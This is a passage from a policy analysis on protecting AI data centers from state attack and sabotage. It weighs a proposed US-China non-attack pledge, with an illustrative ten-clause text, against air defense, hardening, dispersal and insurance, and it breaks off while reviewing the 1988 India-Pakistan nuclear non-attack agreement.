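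This argument fits cloud data centers that serve the public. It is much weaker for campuses that train AI models, because few hospitals depend on training. The better argument for sparing those campuses is the danger of war between nuclear powers. Hu Xijin's proposal to answer an attack on Chinese data centers by hitting the American mainland shows how quickly such an attack could escalate. A crisis could also begin without a strike. A speech published by Tsinghua CISS, a security studies center in Beijing, warns that AI-enabled cyber incidents "could easily be misinterpreted as intentional escalation". Training runs fail for ordinary reasons, and a government that expects sabotage will suspect it. If both governments had promised not to sabotage each other's sites and had agreed on whom to call, they might respond to a failure by first asking the other side about it.

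Both countries also own sites that they cannot easily defend. The five largest American sites in Epoch AI's estimates together have about 4.9 million H100-equivalents, while the two Chinese sites at Horinger and Zhangbei have about 211,000. American cloud data centers are also crowded together. Balents (2026), in *The Infrastructure of AI Is a Weapon Now. The Policy Isn't Ready*, counts more than 300 in three Northern Virginia counties near the Pentagon and repeats an estimate that they carry 70 percent of the world's internet traffic. That share is hard to verify, but a much smaller one would still make the area an attractive target.

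China may have reason to sign even though, on these numbers, the United States has far more to protect. China is also behind, and under the logic of MAIM the country that is behind has the most use for sabotage. But China has few ways to hit Texas without a missile that might look nuclear, while the United States has stealth bombers and bases in Asia. China would therefore give up an option it could hardly use with conventional weapons, and the Americans would give up one that Stokes has asked them to study. China's losses would also be harder to replace, because American export controls restrict the chips it can buy. The trade looks reasonable for physical strikes, but China is strong in hacking, so it would give up more there and might ask for something else in return.

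### The nearest proposals

Governments have discussed such promises for cyberattacks since at least 2015. The Verge Today's *Us china negotiating cyber arms control accord* described talks that September on a pact not to use cyberattacks against each other's infrastructure. It reported that enforcement would probably be difficult because the source of a cyberattack is often unclear and a state can hire someone else to carry it out. The agreement Presidents Obama and Xi announced later that month dealt mainly with the theft of trade secrets.

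In 2017 Microsoft called for a Digital Geneva Convention, under which governments would promise not to hack civilian targets in peacetime. In 2023 the German Council on Foreign Relations made a narrower proposal, under which pairs of states would declare that they will not conduct cyber operations against selected critical infrastructure. This is the closest existing model for a two-state pledge on data centers, but the states would have to include data centers in the selected infrastructure and rule out bombing as well as cyber operations.

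In the Carnegie Europe article *Why the World Needs a New Cyber Treaty for Critical Infrastructure*, Pawlak and Géry (2024) argue for a global treaty instead. They expect governments to resist a ban on attacks, so their treaty would mainly require states to secure their own infrastructure, help victims and report on what they had done. For any ban in the treaty, they suggest defining forbidden effects rather than forbidden targets, because a list of targets can imply that attacks on anything else are allowed. For data centers, a rule about effects would probably have covered the strikes on Yandex, which cut off services across Russia, but it would not cover strikes on a campus that only trains models.

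If each state chooses its own critical infrastructure, some may list too much. Pawlak and Géry report that under an EU cybersecurity directive most member states identified fewer than 500 operators of essential services, while Finland identified almost 11,000. They think the cost of looking after so many would discourage states from listing more than they should. But in a non-attack agreement, governments would have a strong incentive to list too many sites, because listing a site would put little burden on its owner and restrain only the other side.

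In 2015, UN member states adopted eleven voluntary norms for cyberspace. Three concern critical infrastructure: states should not intentionally damage it, should protect their own, and should help other states that ask. The first of these, norm 13f, covers only cyber activity that damages infrastructure or impairs public services and that also breaks a state's existing obligations under international law. Pawlak and Géry conclude that it offers less protection than general international law does, and that the norms as a whole have had a negligible effect.

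Two UN working groups have discussed these rules since 2018, and a permanent forum, the Global Mechanism, is taking over from them. UNIDIR suggested in April 2026 that the forum take up the protection of dual-use infrastructure and data. The Global Mechanism would be the natural place for a multilateral proposal on data centers, but it is a discussion forum and works slowly.

The Red Cross is developing a digital emblem, an electronic counterpart of the red cross painted on ambulances. D'Cunha and Vignati explain in *IHL's lighthouse navigating towards a digital emblem* that hospitals and relief agencies would attach an authenticated marker to their digital assets. Hackers could read the marker without alerting the owner, which matters because attackers would not check for it if doing so revealed them. No central body would issue the emblem. The Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes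 technical standards for the internet, started a working group on it in July 2025. The Red Cross wants states to write the finished emblem into the law of war.

The digital emblem will mark only medical and humanitarian assets, which the law already protects. In a shared data center, it could show a hacker which servers belong to a hospital, and the hacker might then leave them alone, but a drone strike on the hall would destroy them along with everything else there.

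In October 2024 the Red Cross movement and the states party to the Geneva Conventions adopted a resolution on protecting civilians from cyber operations in war. A further document on applying the law of war to such operations is expected, according to ICRC's *Preventing ICT Threats to Civilian Populations in Times of Armed Conflict* (2026). But these efforts do not address the weapons that Iran, Russia and Ukraine used against data centers in 2026.

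### The talks between the United States and China

Trump and Xi discussed AI in Beijing in May 2026 and told their officials to set up a channel, according to CNAS. In September, during Xi's state visit to Washington, they agreed to hold a regular dialogue and open a communication channel for AI incidents, according to *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), which quotes both governments. The White House calls the talks the "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and China's State Council calls them the "AI Dialogue", but the difference is mostly in wording, because Trump uses "super intelligence" as a new name for AI in general. They also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026).

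A channel for talks does not commit either country to sparing data centers. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026), in *Before the first AI crisis*, point out that the September summit ended without a formal AI agreement. The presidents met again in Shenzhen on November 19 and agreed on "minimum guardrails", according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026), which also reported that Washington had tightened its limits on selling advanced AI chips to China just before the meeting. Ng (2026), in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, lists chips and export controls among the disputes still open. The published accounts of these meetings mention no promise to spare data centers.

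The two countries have one earlier result to build on. In Lima in 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans must keep control over any decision to use nuclear weapons. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, written before the September summit, called this the only concrete AI understanding between them. It adds that the channel behind an earlier round of talks, in Geneva, did not continue after the administration changed in Washington. Any pledge would therefore need a routine that officials follow every year, whoever is president.

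Some Chinese experts favor narrow agreements on AI. According to the newsletter aisafetychina, a scholar named Sun thinks a total ban on AI in nuclear command systems is unrealistic and that the key is to agree on red lines both sides can accept. In China Daily, an expert named Teng proposes emergency channels for use after an AI-enabled attack on critical systems and would limit cooperation to shared risks, as Washington and Moscow did in the Cold War. A promise not to attack certain data centers would be similarly narrow, since neither side would have to slow its AI development. But both governments have been wary of written commitments on military AI. The Free Press Journal's *US, China Skip Joint AI Warfare Pledge As Global Divide Deepens* reports that neither signed a non-binding declaration on the subject that Britain, France, Germany and others endorsed.

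### Four possible designs

An agreement could take at least four forms. No draft of any of them exists, so the table describes how each would most naturally work.

| Design | What it covers | Who checks | What ends the protection | Does cyberattack count? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-state pledge with lists | Sites that each state names to the other | Each state watches the other | Withdrawal, or removal of a site from the list | Only if the text says so |
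| Special protection by treaty | A class of data centers in every member state | Nobody in advance; investigators and courts afterwards | Military use beyond a limit set in the treaty | Unclear unless the treaty defines "attack" |
| Certified civilian sites | Sites that inspectors find free of military work | A neutral inspection body | Loss of the certificate, after a warning | Yes, if the rules name it |
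| Wartime truce | Sites or regions that the warring sides name | The warring sides, perhaps with a mediator | An expiry date or an alleged violation | Often left vague |

A two-state pledge is the easiest to negotiate and needs no new institution. The lists of nuclear installations that India and Pakistan exchange every January are a working model. But such a pledge protects no other states, and its value depends on the relationship between the two governments.

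Special protection by treaty would go much further, giving data centers the kind of status that dams and nuclear power plants already have. The reason for protecting those sites doesn't apply well to data centers, because destroying a dam floods the valley below it, while destroying a data center mostly harms its customers. The United States has not joined Additional Protocol I and would be unlikely to accept a stricter treaty that covered its own cloud providers' military customers. The word "attack" would also be a problem. D'Cunha and Vignati note that some states don't regard a cyber operation as an attack if it only stops a system from working, so a treaty that left the term undefined might allow a rival to switch a data center off.

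Certification would suit ordinary cloud data centers best. Buzatu and SMEX both want armed forces to keep their work away from civilian servers, and a certificate would reward governments and companies for doing so. Buzatu suggests that states, companies and civil society begin with a process like the one behind the Montreux Document, a non-binding 2008 statement on how international law applies to private military companies. The process would clarify who must audit shared cloud systems and what providers owe their customers. It alone would not produce a certificate that a commander would trust, but it might produce the definitions that inspectors need. The text would also have to make clear that a missing certificate is not evidence of military use. Otherwise an attacker could treat every uncertified site as military, which would reverse the legal presumption that a site is civilian if its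 status is in doubt.

A truce requires the least trust, because each side can retaliate the moment the other breaks it. Russia and Ukraine have already tried pausing attacks on energy sites, and they are the obvious candidates for a similar pause on data centers, since each has now suffered from the other's strikes. Data centers have also come up in American talks with Russia, but the proposal there was for a joint data center, which Sherman (2026), in *Did the United States and Russia Just Agree to Collaborate*, considers a threat to American security. A truce is nearly useless for protecting frontier sites, because it comes after the war has begun and probably after the first strikes.

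The two-state pledge is therefore the most promising design for the United States and China, while certification is better for cloud sites that serve the public. Both could be in force at the same time.

### An illustration: a pledge between the United States and China

The outline below is an illustration. No government has proposed it, and its numbers serve only to make the clauses concrete.

1. Neither state will attack a listed site or help anyone else attack it, in peace or in war.
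2. An attack includes bombing, arson and sabotage, cutting off a site's dedicated power or cooling, and any cyber operation that damages equipment, stops work or corrupts a model in training. Spying is not an attack.
3. Each state may list data centers on its own territory with at least 100 megawatts of IT power, including those under construction.
4. The two governments exchange lists every January 1, with the coordinates, boundary and owner of each site. Either may add a site during the year with 30 days' notice.
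5. Neither state will use a listed site to run command, targeting or intelligence work for military operations. Training a general-purpose model there is allowed, even if the armed forces later use the model.
6. Neither state will hide listed sites from satellites. Each may visit four of the other's sites a year and inspect buildings, power lines and network connections, but not model weights or customers' data.
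7. If a listed site fails for no clear reason, its government may ask the other for an explanation through the incident channel. The other must reply within 24 hours, and neither will retaliate in the meantime.
8. A state that suspects military work at a listed site must present its evidence. If the accused state neither ends the work nor admits an extra visit within 30 days, that site comes off the list. The others stay on it.
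9. A site that comes off the list has the ordinary protection of the law of war.
10. Either state may withdraw with a year's notice. Notice given during a war between them takes effect when the war ends.

The UN Charter already forbids bombing another country in peacetime, so clause 1 matters mostly in war, when the law would allow an attack on any listed site that became a military objective. In peacetime, the main addition is clause 2's ban on cyber sabotage, the step that MAIM relies on most. The ban would not cover espionage, because neither government would give it up.

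The threshold in clause 3 uses power because analysts can estimate it from satellite images. A threshold based on chips would better measure what a site can do but would be harder to check. A power supply of 100 megawatts supports about 118,000 H100-equivalents at the efficiency of Colossus 2 and about 48,000 at the efficiency of Horinger. Horinger, at 170 megawatts, would still qualify, so China would have a site to list. The threshold would also keep either side from listing thousands of ordinary server rooms.

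The pledge is deliberately limited to data centers a country has "on its own territory," but this leaves out Stargate UAE, the sites in Johor and the American data centers in Asia that Hu named as targets. Because of this limit, negotiators would also have to find wording about Taiwan that both sides could sign, and that alone could prevent an agreement.

Without the visits in clause 6, a government that promised not to attack would give up the leverage that Hendrycks and colleagues want to use to win inspections. Other researchers see agreements as a supplement to the threat of attack. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) suggests an early international ban on putting data centers in bunkers or submarines, so that states can trust each other not to have secret projects. The ban could accompany this pledge, but it has a different purpose, which is to keep sites open to attack.

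### Could a pledge shield military computing?

An unconditional pledge would let an army protect its targeting software by moving it into a listed data center, which is a good reason not to sign one. Clause 5 forbids this, and the restriction may hamper armed forces less than they would expect. Urgent military work runs better on computers close to the fighting, and a campus in Indiana or Inner Mongolia is far from any likely front. Proximity matters less for large language models, which often take seconds to answer wherever they run.

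Training is a harder case. Chinese negotiators could fairly ask why the New Carlisle data center should count as civilian when it helped train Claude, which the American military reportedly used against Iran. But AI companies sell the same models to armed forces and to the public, so a rule against training anything an army might use would exclude most of the sites the pledge is meant to protect.

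Under Clause 5, the pledge will protect some facilities that have military value. In a war, either side could still attack servers running a model for the enemy's army, subject to the usual rules, as long as those servers were not at the training site. A government that considers the training site too dangerous to leave standing should not sign.

### Do lists show an enemy where to aim?

Lists of data centers add little information about sites that everyone can already see. In April, according to Stratheia, an outlet linked to Iran's Revolutionary Guard published a video that used Google Maps to locate the Stargate campus in Abu Dhabi. Epoch AI's public estimates cover many more sites, and a rival's intelligence service surely has better estimates.

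The objection is stronger for China, because much less is public about its data centers and a list could reveal a site that American planners had missed. China could leave such a site off its list and give up protection for it. Secret military data centers would stay off both countries' lists anyway. An enemy could use the lists to narrow its search for them, but would still have to search through thousands of ordinary data centers that were too small to list.

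### Can anyone check what a site computes?

Outsiders currently can't reliably tell whether a data center runs military software. Cloud companies keep moving work between sites, so an inspector who found none one day would know little about what the site was running the next.

Researchers have proposed several partial remedies. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) borrows methods from the International Atomic Energy Agency, the UN's nuclear inspectorate. Tamper-evident cameras would show whether anyone had moved or replaced chips, and inspectors would compare a building with its plans during construction to rule out hidden rooms. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) considers checking a company's account of its computing work by rerunning part of that work in a data center that both sides trust, perhaps in a neutral country. Each side would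 have to be confident that no chipmaker or supplier had built a back door into the hardware, which might take years of joint work. The cameras and building checks are close to existing practice, but they would show more about where the chips are than about what they are computing.

A non-attack pledge needs much less checking than a treaty that limits AI development, because no inspector has to confirm that a listed site was bombed. Covert sabotage is the exception, and the 24-hour question in clause 7 is a weak remedy because a guilty government can lie. The question would still help in the more common case of an ordinary failure, if the government that asked believed the answer.

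The ban on military work in clause 5 depends on inspection, and the visits would catch only the more obvious violations, such as a new military network connection or a guarded hall the operator could not explain. The pledge keeps the penalty small, so a wrong accusation or a successful deception affects only one site.

### What about countries that don't sign?

A pledge between Washington and Beijing would not bind Iran, Russia or Ukraine, which carried out the best-documented attacks on data centers in 2026, so it would not have protected Amazon's sites in the Gulf or Yandex's in Russia. An armed group would be even less likely to respect it. The pledge would be meant to prevent an attack by one nuclear power on another, which is rarer than a drone strike on a cloud data center but could do far more damage.

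Other countries could still cause a crisis between the two signatories. If an arsonist set fire to a data center in Ohio, Americans might suspect a Chinese operation, and the attacker might want them to. The incident channel gives Beijing a way to deny involvement quickly, and clause 1 forbids helping anyone else carry out an attack. Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment, quoted by ThePrint, says that both governments want to be able to manage a cross-border crisis. They could plan now for how to find out who attacked a data center.

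Russia could join a similar pledge later, and so could states that host American sites, such as the UAE. Each new member would bring its own disputes and idea of what counts as military work. Companies would still have to protect their buildings from everyone outside the pledge. None of the ten clauses would prohibit air defenses or thicker walls built against drones.

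## The case for hardening and dispersing data centers

A pledge between Washington and Beijing would not stop an Iranian drone, and either government could break it. Some analysts would therefore rely on protection, which does not depend on an attacker's promise. Connor Martin, in his Council on Foreign Relations article on the Yandex strikes, argues that governments and companies can take steps to reduce the risk. He says data centers are vulnerable because they are very large, stay in one place, and have closely integrated systems. They cannot be relocated the way the United States moved its B-1 bombers out of Britain in October.

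In their Modern War Institute article, Vogt and Kollars point to plans for an 11-gigawatt site in Texas and a 7.2-gigawatt one in Montana. They write that if much of the economy comes to depend on a few dozen such campuses, defense planners will have to protect them from sabotage, cyberattacks and conventional strikes. Bloomberg Government's *Data Centers Confront Rising Cyber and Physical Security Threats* reports that the retired admiral Mark Montgomery told a House subcommittee that the resilience of data centers deserves as much attention as the debate over building them. The Pentagon has not yet fully extended the dispersed design of its next cloud contract to AI data centers, according to Defense.info.

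### Air defense and its price

An air defense combines sensors that find incoming weapons, jammers that disrupt their guidance signals, and interceptors that shoot them down. Emirati planners are adding interceptors and jammers to the design of their AI campus, according to *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026), a Reuters report in The Straits Times. *UN adviser says AI data centres now major military targets* (Kitson, 2026) reports that Mehdi Paryavi, a UN adviser who founded a data center think tank, also suggests missile defenses such as Israel's Iron Dome.

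A campus with one gigawatt of IT power costs about $38 billion, according to Epoch AI's cost model, including $12 billion for land, buildings and utility works. In 2019 the US Army paid $373 million for two Iron Dome batteries with 240 interceptors, or about $187 million per battery. Raytheon, which helps make the system, says one battery can defend nearly 60 square miles (about 150 square kilometers). The Abu Dhabi campus, as first planned, would cover only 26 square kilometers. Iron Dome is designed for rockets, drones and other short-range threats, so a site at risk from ballistic missiles would need something like the American Patriot. By a common estimate, a new Patriot battery costs about $1.1 billion with its missiles. Against ballistic missiles, it protects an area a few tens of kilometers across at most.

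| Site | Cost to build and equip | One Iron Dome battery | One Patriot battery | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 megawatts | $3.8 billion | 4.9% | 29% | 34% |
| 435 megawatts | $16.5 billion | 1.1% | 6.7% | 7.8% |
| 1,000 megawatts | $38 billion | 0.5% | 2.9% | 3.4% |

The percentages cover only the purchase. Crews and replacement missiles would add costs every year, and both prices are several years old. But even if both prices had doubled, the two batteries would cost less than 7 percent as much as a gigawatt campus.

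Small sites fare much worse. A company that spreads its chips over many places to survive an attack makes each place more expensive to defend, unless the sites are close enough to share a battery. Paryavi would rather concentrate Europe's data centers in a few heavily secured zones than scatter them, and given these numbers, he has a point about air defense. But in a zone with a single battery, an attacker has only one defense to overwhelm. Each Iron Dome battery in the Army's order came with 120 interceptors, so a crew firing two at each target would run out after 60 targets. In the Gulf, a few drones got past the defenders.

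The equipment also needs trained operators. Alexey Lukatsky, a consultant at the Russian security company Positive Technologies, told the state outlet Vesti in October that Russia had only just begun to let private companies buy such technology, and that these companies had no staff who knew how to use it. If soldiers run the battery instead, the battery itself becomes a military objective, and a near miss could damage the campus next door.

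### Shelter and underground building

Walls and earth protect against weapons that get past the air defenses. The UAE is considering blast-resistant concrete and may put some data centers underground, with the most sensitive systems, including military ones, inside mountains in the north and northeast. Operators in the United States, China and Europe already run data centers in old mines, Cold War bunkers and caves. The Russian technology site ServerNews reported on November 2 that the telecom company Rostelecom was looking into underground data centers with the mining company Nornickel. *Russia wants to camouflage its data centers to stop them being bombed* (Cawley, 2026) covers proposals to hide the ones above ground.

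Stronger walls are probably affordable. If blast-resistant construction added 25 percent to the $12 billion for land, buildings and utility works, a gigawatt campus would cost $3 billion more. Adding both air defense batteries would bring protection to about 11 percent of the total cost. The 25 percent is an assumption, and the true figure will depend on the weapon, because concrete that stops fragments and a small drone is much cheaper than concrete that stops a ballistic missile.

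Hendrycks and colleagues think burying a large AI site could cost several hundred billion dollars. A gigawatt campus inside a mountain would also still need power lines, fiber, and enough cooling equipment outside to remove a gigawatt of heat. An attack on that equipment could stop the work, but the chips would survive. That is still a large gain, because the chips are the most expensive part of the site and the hardest to replace.

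Underground halls best suit small, valuable systems, such as a government's records or a stored copy of a model. Camouflage might hide an ordinary data center among warehouses, but not a campus that draws as much power as a city.

### Backup power and spare parts

Most data centers already have diesel generators, along with batteries that power the servers until the generators start. This backup protects against a short power cut, including one caused by an attack on the grid. In a longer outage, a frontier site would be limited by its fuel supply. A generator burns roughly a quarter of a liter of diesel per kilowatt-hour, so a gigawatt of servers would need about six million liters a day, or some 200 tanker truckloads. An operator could make its fuel last longer by pausing training and running only the services that customers need most.

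*When Geopolitics Disrupts the Cloud* (2026), a briefing by the law firm McGuireWoods, predicts that many outages will begin off-site, at ports, pipelines, power plants or transmission lines. A second grid connection helps only if it doesn't depend on the same power plant as the first. Spare transformers and cooling units stored elsewhere would shorten repairs, but operators would have to buy them in a tight market. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Data Centers at Risk* (2025) warns that shortages of copper, transformer steel or optical components slow both the data center industry and the military.

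### Copying services and model weights

Copying data is an easy way to protect it, as customers in the Gulf and Russia learned in 2026. Murat Kantarcioglu, a computer scientist quoted in Virginia Tech's *Expert* (2026), says the spare equipment inside a data center covers only routine failures. The copy therefore has to be in another data center, which should be in another region.

Model weights are easy to copy. Meta's Llama 4 Behemoth has two trillion weights, which take up four terabytes at two bytes each. A 10-gigabit-per-second business line could send them to another country in under an hour. A company can also periodically save the state of an unfinished model and send that elsewhere. But each copy gives thieves another place to steal the model from.

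Keeping a service running is more expensive, because a copy is useless without chips to run it on. If a company spreads a service over *N* equal sites and wants to survive the loss of any one, it needs *N*/(*N* − 1) times the capacity it uses. For a service that needs one gigawatt, at Epoch AI's $38 billion per gigawatt, the spare capacity costs:

- $38 billion with two sites
- $9.5 billion with five sites
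- $3.8 billion with eleven sites

Even the cheapest of these costs about three times as much as the two air defense batteries for a single campus. But a company could use the spare chips for research that it can interrupt, and they protect against fires, floods and software failures as well as missiles. Companies that want several sites for ordinary reasons will get much of this protection at little extra cost.

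### Splitting one training run across sites

A large training run is harder to spread across sites because its chips have to exchange data constantly. In each step, the chips process a batch of text, calculate a small correction to every weight in the model, and combine and apply these corrections before the next step begins. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) describes the simplest way to divide this work, called data parallelism. Each site has its own copy of the model and processes part of the batch, then all the sites synchronize, so one slow site delays the others.

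The delay at each step has two parts:

synchronization time ≈ (length of the network × 5 microseconds per kilometer) + (size of the corrections ÷ capacity of the links)

Light takes about five microseconds to travel a kilometer through glass fiber, and engineers can't shorten that delay, but spending more can increase the capacity of the links. Ordinary home connections have far too little capacity for naive data parallelism. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale* calculates that training a model with 671 billion weights this way would take 5,000 years. Newer methods send much less data.

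Dedicated fiber would let distant sites train a model together with little delay. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* describes a 10-gigawatt training run spread over 23 American sites, each next to a gas power plant with 300 to 800 megawatts to spare. A 4,800-kilometer ring of fiber would connect them. The hypothetical model has 72 trillion weights and trains for 100 days in about 1.8 million steps of 4.8 seconds each. Light takes 24 milliseconds to go around the ring. At two bytes per weight, the corrections come to about 1.15 million gigabits, which links of six petabits (six million gigabits) per second would carry in about 190 milliseconds. Each synchronization would therefore take roughly 220 milliseconds, less than 5 percent of a step. Even if computing stopped during every synchronization, the run would finish at most five days late.

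The network would cost about $410 million: $290 million for the fiber and $120 million for switches. That is less than 1 percent of the cost of building the data centers. The links would need 30 times the capacity of MAREA, a major transatlantic cable, so a company could not rent them after an attack and would have to build them beforehand.

Nobody has trained a model this way on 23 distant sites, but companies have done parts of it. Lockwood reports in *Multicluster training* that Google trained Gemini across several sites, with each group of 4,096 chips holding one copy of the model. NVIDIA sells chips and offers software for training across distant data centers, and it has tested the approach with a model of 340 billion weights at two sites 1,000 kilometers apart. Li, Golden and colleagues (2026) describe in *ScaleAcross Explorer* how Meta moved from 16,000 GPUs in one building for Llama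 3 to more than 100,000 in several buildings for Llama 4. Meta kept the heaviest exchanges within a single zone of a building, so only 11.3 percent of the traffic crossed between buildings.

Li and colleagues also tested the effect of reducing the capacity between clusters, which they connected through spools of fiber up to 500 kilometers long. The best way to divide the work depended on the model. Many current models are mixtures of experts, which contain many specialized sections and use only a few for each word. Under data parallelism, the sites have to exchange corrections for all the experts, including those that were barely used. The alternative is pipeline parallelism, in which each site handles different layers of the model and passes its results on.

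With links at one sixteenth of full capacity, pipeline parallelism gave a 49.4 percent speedup for a model with 128 experts. For a model without experts, data parallelism was 28.5 percent faster. These tests used 128 and 64 GPUs. In simulations of 100,000 GPUs training a model without experts, the gap between the two methods was at most 6.6 percent. Packet loss is also a problem, because Meta loses more than 20 times as much data in transit between regions as inside a building.

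A company that plans for several sites can probably limit the slowdown to a few percent, while one that has to improvise after an attack would lose far more speed. In Epoch's design, losing an average site would remove about 4 percent of the computing power. The training run would stop until engineers restarted it on the other 22 sites from the last saved state. If all the computing were on a single campus, the same attack could end the run. Splitting the work between two buildings on one campus takes similar engineering but gives little protection against an attack.

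Epoch nevertheless expects companies to prefer a single large campus where they can get the power. Every long link adds a point of failure, permits differ from state to state, and a future training method might need faster connections than long fiber can provide. Epoch expects companies to spread out mainly for runs above 10 gigawatts, which almost no single place could power. Some of the work is already easier to spread out, because generating practice data and letting a model attempt tasks require much less communication than the first stage of training. Companies will therefore probably disperse to get enough electricity, and any protection from attack will be a side effect.

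### Siting away from likely wars

Building data centers far from an enemy is often the cheapest way to protect them. Vogt and Kollars think that the interior of the United States or China offers some protection from all but the most aggressive attacks. They worry more about three other places. Russia could threaten new sites in northern Norway, Sweden and Finland, especially through sabotage short of open war. Taiwan is building AI data centers in the south of the island, which could give China a reason to fight for an area that most invasion scenarios neglect. In Johor, Malaysia, where American and Chinese companies have built next to each other, Beijing might use diplomatic pressure during a regional war to cut American companies off from their own equipment.

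The Abu Dhabi campus is an example of a badly chosen site. It is close to Al Dhafra Air Base, which hosts American troops and which Iran has attacked during the war. Companies went there for cheap energy and Emirati money, and probably expected the base to make the area safer. The first phase, one gigawatt for $30 billion, is expected to continue with some added protection, while the rest will probably be spread around the country. G42 says work is progressing as planned.

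Moving inland has its own risks. According to *AI data center boom is concentrating risks brokers haven't fully mapped* (Rosanes, 2026), the insurance broker Howden found that 20 American locations account for about 80 percent of the data center floor space hit by severe tornadoes and hail over the past ten years. The insurer FM reports that 64 percent of the capacity under construction in the United States is outside the traditional hubs, much of it in storm-prone areas. For a company in peacetime, hail is a more likely problem than an attack. Lawfare points out that sites abroad are also easier to tamper with because they are farther from American oversight.

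### Computers in orbit

Some companies want to put AI chips on satellites, where sunlight would power them and no drone or arsonist could reach them. Heat is a problem there too, because a satellite has no air or water to carry it away and can only radiate it into space. A panel at room temperature radiates about 460 watts per square meter from each side. A gigawatt of chips would therefore need about one square kilometer of radiators and two and a half square kilometers of solar cells at 30 percent efficiency, far more than anyone has put in orbit.

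Putting data centers in orbit would not remove the limits on splitting a training run, either. Satellites that train one model together need very fast links, so they would have to fly close to each other and lose much of the benefit of dispersal. The United States, Russia, China and India have each destroyed one of their own satellites with a missile, so satellites would offer little protection from the few countries that could also hit a campus in Texas. Satellites could still be useful for keeping copies of weights or running a small model after an attack on the ground.

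### Does protection invite larger weapons?

An attacker who can't damage a site with drones may use something heavier. Russia has already fired a ballistic missile at a data center in Kyiv. If walls only lead the attacker to switch weapons, the defender has wasted its money, and a larger warhead would endanger more people in any nearby city.

But fewer attackers have the heavier weapons. Many governments and armed groups can get cheap drones, and anyone can try arson. Accurate ballistic missiles are scarcer and more expensive, and their owners have other uses for them. Protection against drones and intruders would have been worth having at every site that Iran and Ukraine hit in 2026, even though it would not stop a determined great power. The case for deep shelters that might survive a missile is much weaker. They cost far more, and a rival government might take them for preparations to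 build superintelligence in protected facilities.

### Does dispersal just expose more places?

Twenty-three sites need 23 sets of guards, and each site has its own staff, suppliers and grid connection for an enemy to exploit. If each site independently has a 1 percent chance of being destroyed in a given year, a company with one campus has a 1 percent chance of losing everything. A company with 23 equal sites has a 21 percent chance of losing at least one, but almost no chance of losing them all. On average, both lose 1 percent of their computing power a year. Dispersal makes losses more frequent but smaller, which is better for a company that could not survive losing everything at once.

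The assumption that sites face independent risks is too optimistic, because a war would endanger many of them at once. Dispersal also works better within one country than across several, since each new host country has its own enemies and an attack there could draw in the company's home government. Concentration is risky too, though. South Korea's defense data center brought together more than a thousand military computer systems, and in 2016 North Korean hackers stole about 235 gigabytes of classified files from it, according to War on the Rocks. Hackers can reach sites that are far apart, but putting everything on one network makes their work easier.

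### Who pays for the risk of war?

Ordinary property insurance usually excludes war, so owners buy separate cover. Hoffman (2026), in *The cost of 'war insurance' in the Gulf has risen 1,900%*, cites figures from the broker Aon showing that the annual price of a $100 million policy against war and terrorism in the region rose from $250,000 before the war to $5 million by April, or 5 percent of the insured value. At that rate, covering the first phase of the Abu Dhabi campus would cost $1.5 billion a year, more than a new Patriot battery. Owners probably couldn't buy that much cover, since even before the war the limit was about $3 billion per property, a tenth of what the first phase costs.

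The general insurance market for large data centers is bigger, at up to $15 billion according to the broker Willis, as reported in InsuranceERM's *Data centre insurance capacity hits $15bn but fresh cedant approach needed* (2026). This is still less than half the cost of a gigawatt campus. McGuireWoods expects some insurers to refuse cyberattack claims by blaming a foreign state whose involvement nobody has proved.

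Companies will pay for protection themselves where the danger is obvious. Spread over five years, the $1.3 billion for both batteries is about $260 million a year, or 0.7 percent of the cost of a gigawatt campus. Not counting crews and repairs, that is worth paying if it lowers the yearly chance of losing the campus by at least 0.7 percentage points. Such a reduction is plausible in Abu Dhabi, where insurers were charging 5 percent, though their price also covers partial damage and profit. Few executives would think the danger was that high in Ohio. Paryavi concedes that protection may also slow construction, and companies racing to build the largest site will resist any delay.

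The objection that companies won't pay is therefore mostly right for the sites that matter most in a rivalry between the United States and China. That is a reason for governments to pay for protection or make it a condition of permits and military contracts. A company counts its own losses, but an outage also hurts its customers, and the loss of a frontier site might weaken the whole country. American Security Project's *Securing U.S. AI Infrastructure* (2026) asks Congress for a single federal framework that would update data center security and remove obstacles to construction. *Data Is Physical; Its Security Must Be, Too* (Rajic, 2026) also urges policymakers to consider physical protection.

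Public money would go furthest on backup copies, spare parts and defenses against drones and intruders. All of these help against many attackers, and copies and spares also help against storms. Missile defense for every campus is harder to justify. Buying both batteries for all 99 sites in Epoch AI's database would cost about $128 billion, and the armed forces would want many of the same interceptors for their own bases.

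## Have promises to spare nuclear sites held?

Supporters of a non-attack agreement think rivals can keep such a promise even while fighting each other. Hendrycks and colleagues expect governments to break any promise that has no force behind it, and the draft treaty to ban superintelligence is based on the same expectation. No state has yet promised to spare data centers, but several have promised to spare nuclear sites. India and Pakistan promised this to each other in 1988 and appear to have kept their word. A wider treaty rule protects nuclear power plants, but Russia attacked one anyway. The most informative cases are those in which a government had something to gain by attacking.

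### The agreement between India and Pakistan

In June 1981 Israeli jets bombed Osirak, an unfinished reactor in Iraq. Pakistan was then enriching uranium at Kahuta, near Islamabad, and feared that India would attack it in the same way. According to South Asian Voices, a journal of the Stimson Center, India and Israel reportedly explored plans for such an attack. *Assessing the Efficacy of the India-Pakistan Agreement on Prohibition of Attack* (Mehmood, 2024) reports that in 1983 Pakistan's chief nuclear scientist responded by warning his Indian counterpart that if India hit the sites around Islamabad, Pakistan would hit nuclear facilities in Mumbai.

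In December 1985 Rajiv Gandhi, India's prime minister, and General Zia-ul-Haq, Pakistan's president, publicly promised not to attack each other's nuclear sites. Officials then needed three rounds of talks to agree on a text. Pakistan wanted a clause requiring regular contact about how the agreement was working. India suspected that this would lead to inspections, and Pakistan dropped the clause. The two foreign secretaries signed the agreement in Islamabad on December 31, 1988.

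Akhtar and Neog (2024), in *Through the Sands of Time*, reprint the full text, which has only three articles:

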